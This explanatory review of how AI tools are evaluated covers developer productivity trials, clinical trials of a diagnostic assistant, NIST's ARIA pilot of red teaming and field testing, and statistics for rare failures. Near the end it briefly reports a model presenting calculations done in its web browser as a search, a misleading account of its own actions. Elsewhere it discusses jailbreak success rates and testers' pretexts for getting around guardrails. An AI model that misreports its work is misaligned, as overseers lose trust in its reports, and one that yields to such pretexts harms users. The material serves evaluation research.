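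*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI. But the time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change were all growing several times faster than those gains.

These data come from ordinary work rather than a randomised trial, so other changes in the teams may have contributed. Growth rates are also hard to weigh against each other. A team whose reviewing time doubles from two hours a week to four may still spend less time overall if AI saves ten hours of programming. Researchers would need to add up the whole team's hours to find out.

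AI may also affect students when only their teachers use it. The draft study *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier school experiment, thinks teachers may be having AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, which would leave their students with poorer material.

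### Keeping the comparison fair

To measure what AI adds, researchers need people who are willing to work without it. METR had much more trouble recruiting them for its second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI.

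Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 20 minutes on each. Two more tasks each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI reduces the total for all ten tasks from 56 hours to about 17, a saving of 69%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 17%.

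METR estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more) and newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of their size. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made task times hard to measure.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks best suited to AI, but the trial would no longer cover work they chose themselves.

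Spillover can also distort the comparison when people in the two groups work together. A clinician who learns from AI Consult to check for anaemia might mention it to a colleague in the control group, who then starts doing the same. Suppose the tool prevents ten errors per 100 visits among clinicians who have it, and colleagues in the control group prevent four per 100 by copying them. The trial would find a difference of six, whereas a trial that kept the groups apart would have found ten, even though the copying meant that the tool prevented more errors in total.

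Agweyu and colleagues could not prevent such conversations, because both groups worked in the same clinics. Clinicians from different groups also treated some of the same patients, and a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some of the control group. The trial began four days after the first Penda study ended, so lessons from that rollout may already have spread.

Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole groups, as they did with the Turkish classes. But Penda had only 16 clinics, and with eight on each side, differences between clinics could easily have hidden the tool's effect.

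### Rare harms, local results and old models

The second Penda trial included nearly 10,000 patients, which was still too few to detect rare harms. During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these cases to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group had been hospitalised or had died. With numbers this small, the trial could not show whether the tool had caused or prevented a few serious cases. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

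Some harms are also hard to see. The experts who checked AI Consult's advice looked at red alerts, but a clinician might be more easily misled by a green tick beside a wrong diagnosis. In the first study, doctors found a diagnostic error in about 21% of the visits that ended in green for diagnosis. The tool could therefore have given false reassurance about many mistakes, but the figure does not show how often it misled anyone, because it includes visits in which the clinician could not see the tick.

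The results may not carry over to other places, because Penda is a private urban network with electronic records and regular audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more from AI Consult, because they have more errors to prevent. But such clinics might lack the data and staff that Penda used to identify and coach clinicians who were ignoring alerts.

Trials like these are slow and take a lot of organising. The researchers needed approval from an ethics committee and several public authorities before the first Penda study could begin. The second trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. By then GPT-4o and the versions of Claude in METR's first trial were old models, and the GPT-4 that the Turkish students used was even older.

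Repeating only part of a trial for each new model would be quicker. Penda can already run AI Consult silently, so it could compare a new model's alerts with the old one's on the same visits before any clinician sees them. That would not show whether clinicians heed the new alerts, or whether they are losing skills by relying on the tool, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise. To check for lost skills, Penda could borrow the Turkish design and ask clinicians who have used AI Consult for a year to work through some practice cases without it.

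## One pilot that used both methods on the same applications

The trials in clinics, schools and workplaces did not include red teaming, so they can't show whether a red team and a group of ordinary users would find the same faults. Comparing separate studies doesn't settle this either, since differences in their results may come from differences between the systems. To compare the methods, evaluators have to use both on the same applications.

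NIST used both red teaming and field testing in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The rules required every application to go through model testing, red teaming and field testing. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said people were involved because human testers can reveal effects that are "not known ahead of time" or that depend on where people use the system.

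### Three harmless tasks

The applications were chatbots built on large language models. Developers could enter them in one or more of three scenarios, which Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) describe in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. Each was a proxy scenario, a harmless task that stands in for a risky one:

- **TV Spoilers:** The application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private data, intellectual property and information about dangerous materials.
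- **Meal Planner:** The application fits recipes and shopping lists to a user's diet, allergies and tastes. The risk under study is that AI may work worse for some groups of users than for others.
- **Pathfinder:** The application plans trips and has to get its facts right, even when the user gets them wrong. The risk is that AI may state falsehoods with confidence.

Schwartz and colleagues set separate questions for each method. Model testing was meant to show whether an application had the required abilities and guardrails. Red teaming was meant to show whether testers could make it violate those guardrails, and under what conditions. Field testing was meant to show whether people come across helpful or harmful information in regular use, whether they notice it, and what they intend to do next.

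The June 2024 *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had contained more ambitious questions. The team wanted to know how many violations red teamers could produce, how often field testers met information with good or bad effects, and whether this differed between demographic groups. By August the team was asking whether these things happened at all, which a small pilot had a better chance of answering.

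The pilot could not have caught the failure in the almond biscuit example, where a parent assumes on Thursday that the chatbot remembers Monday's conversation. ARIA's applications also had to keep no memory of users between sessions, but a field tester who planned one meal in one sitting had no earlier conversation to rely on. Schwartz and colleagues left long-term use for future evaluations.

### Breaking the application and using it

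For the model tests, an engineer typically ran a script. In the television script, a user asks for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers past a certain episode in season 4, then asks about two characters' love interests. The meal script has eight prompts, nearly all about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July: for a vegetarian, for under $50, or for someone with nut allergies or coeliac disease.

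Red teamers and field testers both wrote their own messages, but NIST (2025) gave them very different instructions. It told red teamers to "break" the guardrails and explained what each scenario stood for. In the television task, for example, a red teamer could get the application to reveal an ending or to withhold harmless information about other shows the actors had been in. In the travel task, one suggestion was to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

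Field testers began by chatting about any topic they liked. NIST then asked them to imagine they wanted to plan a meal, plan a trip or learn about a series without spoilers. The instructions didn't mention guardrails or what the tasks stood for. Testers could continue until they felt they had the information they needed.

The two groups therefore had different reasons to stop. A red teamer who receives a correct flight time has failed to cause an error and will probably try something else, whereas a field tester who receives a wrong time may believe it and end the conversation. The field tester's conversation contains fewer attempts to cause an error, but it shows an error that a user accepted.

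The questionnaires differed too. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort this took. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was. They also said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the series.

The testers also came from different populations. According to the plan, the field testers were volunteers from the federal government, while the red teamers came from the public contest that Kennedy and colleagues helped to organise. A difference between the red teaming and field testing results could therefore be partly due to who the testers were.

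### How the scoring tree works

ARIA's evaluators had to combine questionnaire answers with annotators' labels for the recorded dialogues. They built the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which arranges the data as a measurement tree. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) define this kind of metric in *Branching Out*. Individual answers and labels are at the bottom of the tree. Each point above them summarises the points directly beneath it, using a rule the evaluators choose, such as the mean, median or maximum.

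NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means more risk. It published trees for three applications: a travel planner that used a proprietary model, a television discussion application that used an open-source model, and a meal planner that used an open-source model adapted to the task. These trees measure validity and reliability, or whether an application dependably does what its users need. NIST planned to add other qualities later.

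The red teaming branch for the travel application shows how the calculation works. Annotators labelled the dialogues on questions such as whether the application had violated a guardrail and whether the conversation was unnatural. The mean of their scores was 3.52. The testers' own answers contributed a score of 1.98 for successful attacks and 2.50 for irrelevant replies, with a mean of 2.24. The branch is the mean of the annotators' and testers' scores:

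(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

The same application scored 0.72 in model testing and 2.36 in field testing. NIST took the maximum of the three results at the top of the tree, so the overall score was also 2.88. The table shows the overall score that a mean would have given instead.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall score (maximum) | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
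| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Taking the maximum keeps good results from hiding a bad one. If attackers can easily get a meal planner to suggest unsafe recipes, the satisfaction of ordinary users doesn't offset that problem. The drawback is that one method determines the whole score, so the developers of the meal application could have fixed everything the red team found and the overall score would still have been 6.30.

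The maximum also picks up random error. Suppose an application's true score is 3 at all three levels, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measured scores will then average about 3.85. This error is likely to be larger when evaluators have fewer dialogues.

### Where the methods disagreed

The travel application scored highest at the red teaming level, the television application at field testing, and the meal application at model testing. The scores lower in the trees suggest a more complicated explanation than each method catching problems the others miss, though the highest scores alone look like good evidence for that.

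Field testers gave the television application 5.00, the middle of the scale, on three questions about whether it was unhelpful, incomplete or unsatisfying. They gave it 0.0, the lowest possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. Its high field testing score therefore came from users finding it mediocre, not from their noticing that it revealed spoilers.

Annotators of the field testing dialogues gave a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. This doesn't mean that a third of the dialogues contained a violation, because annotators could also answer that they were unable to tell. But they evidently saw problems that the users did not report.

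One possible reason is that people can't always recognise a spoiler. NIST had suggested that field testers ask about series they had never seen or hadn't finished. If the application mentions that a character runs a restaurant, someone still watching the second season can't know that this is how the story ends. Schwartz and colleagues had expected such cases and planned to measure an "exposure-perception gap", the difference between what users see and what they think they have seen.

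The gap may also exist because the questionnaire asked only about spoilers, while annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation. An overcautious application would get a poor score from annotators and a perfect one from users on the spoiler question. Users might also find it incomplete, as these users did. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of violation, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

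Field testing's top score for the television application also depends on the choice of statistic. For field testers' answers, NIST used the median of five scores (0.0, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00), which is 5.00 however low the spoiler score is. Had NIST used the mean, as it did elsewhere in the tree, the users' score would have been 3.33 and the field testing score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then have scored highest for television, as it did for travel.

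A more direct comparison uses a single question that annotators answered at all three levels, whether the application had violated a guardrail:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meals | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red teaming produced higher violation scores than field testing for all three applications, as expected, since red teamers were trying to cause violations and field testers were not. For travel, though, the difference is small enough that chance could easily explain it.

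The meal application's results are harder to explain, because it did worst with the script, which was neither hostile nor especially difficult. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed in model testing. The application may have coped badly with automated prompts sent one at a time. Or the prompts may have poorly imitated how people plan meals.

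The annotators' scores count against the first explanation. The annotators answered five of the same questions about the scripted dialogues and the field testing dialogues. The meal application averaged 6.30 on these questions in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. Neither average includes the users' opinions, so the users' failure to notice problems can't explain the difference.

The other two explanations are plausible. Several of the scripted prompts begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant". If the script sent each prompt on its own, the application had no earlier exchange to refer back to. One prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have wanted. People can also rephrase a question after a bad answer instead of continuing to the next prompt as a script does.

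The meal application's high scores could also be due to chance, since Greenberg and colleagues warn that they came from small samples. A simple follow-up could help to separate these explanations. Evaluators could send the field testers' opening messages to the application by script and have annotators label the replies without knowing where the messages came from. If the scores stayed low, the original prompts would be the likely cause of the bad result. If the scores rose, the application probably needed the back-and-forth of a real conversation.

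In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did much better when tested alone than when people used them. The meal application apparently did worse alone. Evaluators therefore can't correct the results of a model test by assuming that real use will always be worse.

### How far to trust the scores

The users' opinions in the published trees came from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Far more people had enrolled in the red teaming contest. For a full evaluation, Schwartz and colleagues expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. Because at most 19 field testers gave their opinion of each application, a few unusual answers could noticeably change its score.

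NIST did not calculate how uncertain the scores are, so nobody can tell from the trees whether the difference between 3.55 and 4.29 is larger than chance would produce. Greenberg and colleagues are considering several remedies, including bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data to see how much a result varies.

The trees also can't show which of the three applications is best, because each did a different task and NIST states that comparisons between them are not meaningful. Even if they had done the same task, the trees might not have produced a ranking. Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as lower than another only if none of its scores is higher, from the overall score down to the individual answers. The travel application has a lower overall score than the television application but a higher score for guardrail violations in field testing (3.42 versus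 3.26), so neither would rank below the other.

Annotation adds more uncertainty. Seven annotators labelled the dialogues, four of them for risk. Before calibration, which brings annotators' judgements into line, they recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one. They couldn't tell in another 111 cases, and in 223 they skipped the question because of an earlier answer. The calibrated set contains 49 violations and 218 cases without one.

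Violations therefore make up 29% of the clear answers before calibration and 18% in the calibrated set. This suggests that annotators had been applying different standards, although the calibrated set is much smaller and may contain different dialogues. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei had made accounting for annotators' subjectivity an aim of the programme. When annotators disagree about whether a dialogue is a violation, it may be a borderline case. Developers would find it useful to know about such cases, but an average score hides them.

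Some categories had very few labels. Annotators made 964 risk assessments but only 65 assessments of content quality, which included whether replies contained superfluous information. On that question, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to have scored so similarly by chance. NIST may have filled in missing labels with a shared average, in which case we can learn little about any one application from these scores.

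The two main accounts of the pilot also differ in the number of dialogues. NIST counts 508 annotated dialogues, while Greenberg and colleagues refer to annotations of 196 sessions, each with one dialogue. The most likely reason is that 508 covers all seven applications in the pilot and 196 covers only the three published trees. If so, more than half of the annotated dialogues do not appear in any published tree.

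One of the plan's three questions for field testing was what people intended to do after using the application. Field testers were asked how likely they were to cook the suggested meal, but the trees also leave out these answers, so they don't count towards the scores. The answers would in any case measure only intentions, since the pilot did not check whether anyone cooked the meal. NIST's ARIA design document describes a plan to release anonymised dialogues after each series of tests, which would let other researchers relabel them and try different scoring rules.

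### Can a spoiler stand in for a dangerous secret?

NIST did not want testers to extract real personal data, so it had them seek spoilers instead and kept the behaviour the same. Schwartz and colleagues describe this as removing the "what" of a risk while retaining the "how". A tester who wants to know how a series ends may use the same role plays and false pretexts as someone who wants a stranger's address. Spoilers also make testing easier, because members of the public can take part without special permission and annotators don't need to know any biology.

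One weakness in the comparison is that the guardrail in the television task protects the same person who asks for the secret. A user who changes their mind and asks for the ending seems entitled to hear it, but the plan requires the application to refuse even a direct request. Someone who asks for another person's medical record never had the right to see it, so changing their mind makes no difference.

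The defences may differ as well. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons and add a filter to catch them, but these defences may not react to a question about a sitcom. An application could therefore reveal every ending and still protect dangerous information, or the reverse. The harm also differs, because one sentence can ruin a plot but making a dangerous substance takes many correct steps. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the main sequence of tasks even with chatbots.

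The television task is therefore more convincing as a test of how people get around a rule than as a test of whether a system would keep a dangerous secret. To find out how far its results apply to other kinds of information, evaluators could give the same applications a second task, such as protecting invented medical records. If the applications that reveal the most spoilers also reveal the most records, spoilers would be a reasonable proxy for private data, though they might not be a good one for information about weapons. The June draft had gone furthest in comparing spoilers to dangerous information, giving dangerous biological materials as its example of what they stood for.

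The meal task has a different weakness as a proxy for whether AI serves some groups worse than others. An application that gives everybody bad recipes would score badly without treating anyone unequally, and one that serves vegetarians well but people who keep halal badly might get a decent average. Evaluators would have to compare scores between groups, and 19 field testers are too few for that. The travel task hardly needs to be a proxy, because a confident falsehood about a flight is itself an example of the risk under study.

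Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both worked on ARIA, later wrote in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a proxy can mislead when nobody has checked it against what it represents. Their example is assuming that a chatbot that passes a safety filter will behave safely in real use. The test then rewards whatever is easy to count, such as refusals that contain certain keywords.

### Proposals since the pilot

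Reva Schwartz, who founded ARIA, now works at the company Civitaas Insights. In an interview, *Beyond the Benchmark*, she argues that evaluators should find out whether people accept, check or ignore what a chatbot tells them. In 2026 she and other former members of the ARIA team published two proposals for doing this on a larger scale.

One is CIRCLE, the framework for evaluating AI in organisations. Its name stands for six stages: contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate them with a chatbot for schools:

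1. School leaders, teachers and the community describe what worries them, such as teachers and students relying too heavily on the chatbot.
2. Evaluators turn the worry into something they can observe and design a test for it.
3. Teachers with different levels of experience take part in a trial, and evaluators may also recruit people who don't use AI.
4. Evaluators analyse the results, for example by checking how often teachers review the quizzes that the chatbot writes.
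5. They discuss the findings with the people who have to act on them.
6. The school continues to monitor use, and what it learns can lead to a new round of testing.

In the ARIA pilot, NIST matched its questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing had finished. Evaluators who do this are limited to the questions they already asked, and they can choose among them after seeing the answers. In CIRCLE, the people affected decide what to measure before anyone collects data.

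CIRCLE is still a design. The school example is invented, and the paper does not report a completed trial. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is slower and more expensive than running scripts.

The other proposal is meant to spread that cost through trials that many organisations could share. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would run them. Its white paper by Schwartz and Waters describes two main parts, both still in development at the time. In a "testing sandbox", thousands of people would do realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems, while scripts ran the same tasks automatically. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how often people redo the AI's work or stop using the AI.

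Organisations would pay to sponsor trials or to see detailed results. They could propose questions, but the university's policies would govern the methods, the analysis and what FRAME publishes. The white paper contains no results from the sandbox and leaves the exact formulas for the indicators to later work.

The ARIA pilot suggests one problem that FRAME would have to solve. Participants would describe and label their own interactions, but the television users gave the application a perfect score on spoilers while annotators saw violations. People can report that they gave up on a tool or found it slow, but not that it made an error they believed. Under FRAME, a language model would also label the same material, which might catch some of these errors if the model has better information about the subject than the user does.

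Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's approach as *in situ*, but the sandbox would be closer to a laboratory. It would recreate workplace conditions with proxy scenarios so that companies don't have to expose private data. A nurse testing an assistant there would not face a full waiting room, which was one of the difficulties in the Thai clinics.

ARIA has moved more slowly than planned. The 2024 plan scheduled a full evaluation for spring 2025, but in June 2026 NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page still listed only material about the programme and its pilot. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which, according to its abstract, outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Other organisations could use it to plan their own tests, whether or not NIST runs a second one.

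In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme that relies on model testing, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and scheduled its first evaluations for August (Defense One, 2026). Developers submit models, and other organisations supply tests based on non-public data. According to NIST's road map for AITE, the tests must be fully automated, which rules out field testers and red teamers who improvise. At launch, the programme had three tests and results from one model.

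## What each method can say about how often harm occurs

The ARIA pilot scored its applications both under attack and in ordinary use, but a developer couldn't use the scores to estimate how many failures would occur after release. That number also depends on how often people attack the application, which neither red teaming nor field testing measures.

### Adding up attacks and ordinary use

If every conversation is either an attack or ordinary use, then

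overall failure rate = (share of attacks × attack success rate) + (share of ordinary use × base rate)

where the base rate is how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

Suppose a meal planner has a million conversations a month. One in 1,000 is an attempt to get an unsafe menu out of it, and 20% of these attempts succeed. In ordinary use, 0.05% of conversations produce an unsafe menu. The overall rate is

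(0.001 × 0.20) + (0.999 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.0007

or about 700 failures a month, 200 from attacks and 500 from ordinary use. An attack is 400 times as likely to produce a failure as an ordinary conversation, but ordinary conversations outnumber attacks by 999 to 1.

Red teaming can estimate the attack success rate, and field testing can estimate the base rate. Neither can estimate the share of conversations that are attacks, because the organisers decide who attacks. A developer has to look for that share in records of real use, where a careful attacker may resemble an ordinary user. The share strongly affects how many failures come from attacks. If one conversation in 400 were an attack, attacks and ordinary use would cause equally many failures. If one in 100 were, attacks would cause four times as many failures as ordinary use.

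Failures also differ in severity, so a developer deciding what to fix first should multiply each term by the average harm per failure. If a failure caused by an attack did ten times as much harm as one in ordinary use, the 200 attack failures would do four times as much harm in total as the 500 others. For a meal planner, failures in ordinary use are probably more harmful, because a parent who asked for a dinner doesn't know that the menu is unsafe, while someone who tricked the planner into suggesting cashews does. For a chatbot that can explain how to make a weapon, attack failures are probably more harmful, because the attacker is the person most likely to use the answer.

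Neither method measures severity fully. Experts can judge whether the instructions a red team obtained would work, and field testers may report that they would cook a dish. But evaluators have to stop before anyone gets hurt, so they need other evidence, such as hospital records of allergic reactions, to estimate how much harm would follow.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures under three definitions of failure, by multiplying a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries. The narrowest definition includes only harmful replies, while the broadest also includes other replies that should have been refusals, as well as gibberish.

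### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the system. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. If the organisers count attempts, they will report a rate of about 10%. If they instead give every tester ten attempts and count the testers who succeed at least once, they will report about 65%, or about 88% with 20 attempts each. More skilled testers would raise the rate further.

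Organisers' rules on when testers stop and what they submit can also change the rate. For example, IMDA's 60% covered only the replies that testers flagged, so it can't be used as the attack success rate in the formula above.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in published research. One study reported that its attack method worked for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. But the study's researchers had judged the rival on one reply per request and their own method on the best of 392. With that many tries, a request that has a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

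Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. Another team had sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 this way and reported that 31% succeeded on the first reply. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each request, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other team's study had reached 88%. The two teams judged success slightly differently, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage over a single plain request could have come from repetition.

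Mistakes in judging replies can also distort failure rates. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, yet a helpful answer to them counted as a successful attack.

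Annotators' mistakes distort the estimated base rate even more, because safe replies vastly outnumber unsafe ones. Suppose 0.05% of the meal planner's conversations produce an unsafe menu, and annotators mistakenly flag 1% of safe menus. In 100,000 conversations, they would flag about 1,000 safe menus and at most 50 unsafe ones, so the failure rate would look about 20 times as high as it is. Checking every flagged menu a second time would remove many of these false alarms.

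Developers can compare how often attacks succeed before and after a fix if they keep the same requests, number of attempts, tester skill and judging accuracy. To predict how often the system will fail after release, they would also have to match the patience and skill of real attackers, which they can't control and may not know.

### When a test finds no failures

A field test may end without a failure, especially if failures are rare. If each session fails with probability p, the chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. This gives the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n sessions without a failure.

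To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 sessions without a failure. If one session fails, they need about 47,000. With 19 sessions, one for each field tester in the published ARIA results, a failure rate of almost 15% would remain possible even if none failed.

The same caution applies to automated tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a model showed no sign of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could fail more than 1,000 times daily.

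The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every failure, but the ARIA pilot showed that users don't always report failures. If evaluators miss half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 sessions.

Evaluators need far fewer sessions if they know who is at risk. Suppose 5% of the meal planner's conversations are with people who have a nut allergy, and 1% of those conversations produce an unsafe menu. The base rate across all users is then 0.05%, and ruling out a rate that high would take 6,000 sessions with randomly chosen users. Ruling out a 1% rate among people with the allergy would take only 300. The evaluators could then multiply their result by 5% to get a bound for all users, assuming nobody else is at risk. A red team could help them choose whom to recruit by finding which users' requests lead to unsafe menus.

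### Many sessions from few people

Thirty thousand sessions can come from fewer than 30,000 people, but sessions by the same person are not independent. A parent who always mentions the allergy at the start may never get an unsafe menu, however many weeks of dinners they plan, so the hundredth session with that parent adds little to what the first 99 showed.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of sessions by

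1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's sessions are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than sessions by different people. If ρ is 1, they all turn out the same way, and each person counts only once. The table shows the effect when ρ is 0.1:

| People | Sessions per person | Total sessions | Effective number of sessions | Approximate upper bound if none fails |
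|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | about 7,700 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | about 970 | 1 in 320 |

Asking the same 100 people for more sessions would hardly help, because with ρ at 0.1 their effective number of sessions cannot exceed 1,000. But evaluators need repeated sessions to observe growing reliance on a chatbot, so tests of habits and tests for rare failures need different designs.

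The same adjustment applies to patients who share a clinician. In the second trial at Penda, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, or about 94 each. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the trial would have provided about as much information as one with 5,000 independent patients.

### How large a trial has to be

A trial that compares people with and without AI also needs enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. Researchers often express the size of an effect, d, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, they need roughly

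16 / d²

people in each of two groups. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small. It would put the average member of one group ahead of about 58% of the other group. Detecting it takes about 400 people per group, or 800 in total. An effect half that size takes four times as many people. If participants share clinicians or classrooms, researchers have to multiply these numbers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of people in each clinic or class.

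The studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or larger, enough to put the average member of one group ahead of 70% of the other. It could easily miss a smaller effect that would matter a great deal across millions of users.

Measuring rare failures takes far larger trials. Suppose a new warning on the meal planner halves the share of people who are served an unsafe dish, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Detecting this improvement would take about 47,000 people per group. Trials with volunteers are therefore much better at measuring common problems, such as choosing the wrong course of treatment, than rare accidents.

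### Forecasting from small tests

Evaluators can't recruit enough people to observe every rare failure, so researchers have looked for ways to predict these failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues from Anthropic and elsewhere estimated the probability that a query would produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe after one try, but the small probability of a harmful reply helps predict what will happen with more queries.

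The riskiest query in a test tends to become riskier in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query among 10,000 should have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest among 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in each test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

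They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some errors were large, and the average was about a factor of 50, so the method is better for spotting an approaching problem than for estimating it precisely. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

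For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this took little computation. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment with freely written replies. They tested the method only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of queries. They also assumed that queries after release would come from the same mix as those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model, although real attackers do adapt and share methods that work.

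OpenAI has tried to get a more realistic mix of requests by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the new replies for misbehaviour. Because the sample contains attacks and ordinary requests in roughly their real proportions, a developer can estimate the overall failure rate without first working out the share of attacks.

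The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, focusing on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out. They could compare the two approaches in 13 such cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of them. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before did so in only seven, little better than chance. A red team's prompts are also chosen to cause trouble, which is another reason not to use its results to estimate changes in ordinary failure rates.

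OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. One forecast, about a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. However, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked for GPT-5.4, they found no evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than assuming they had not changed since the previous model.

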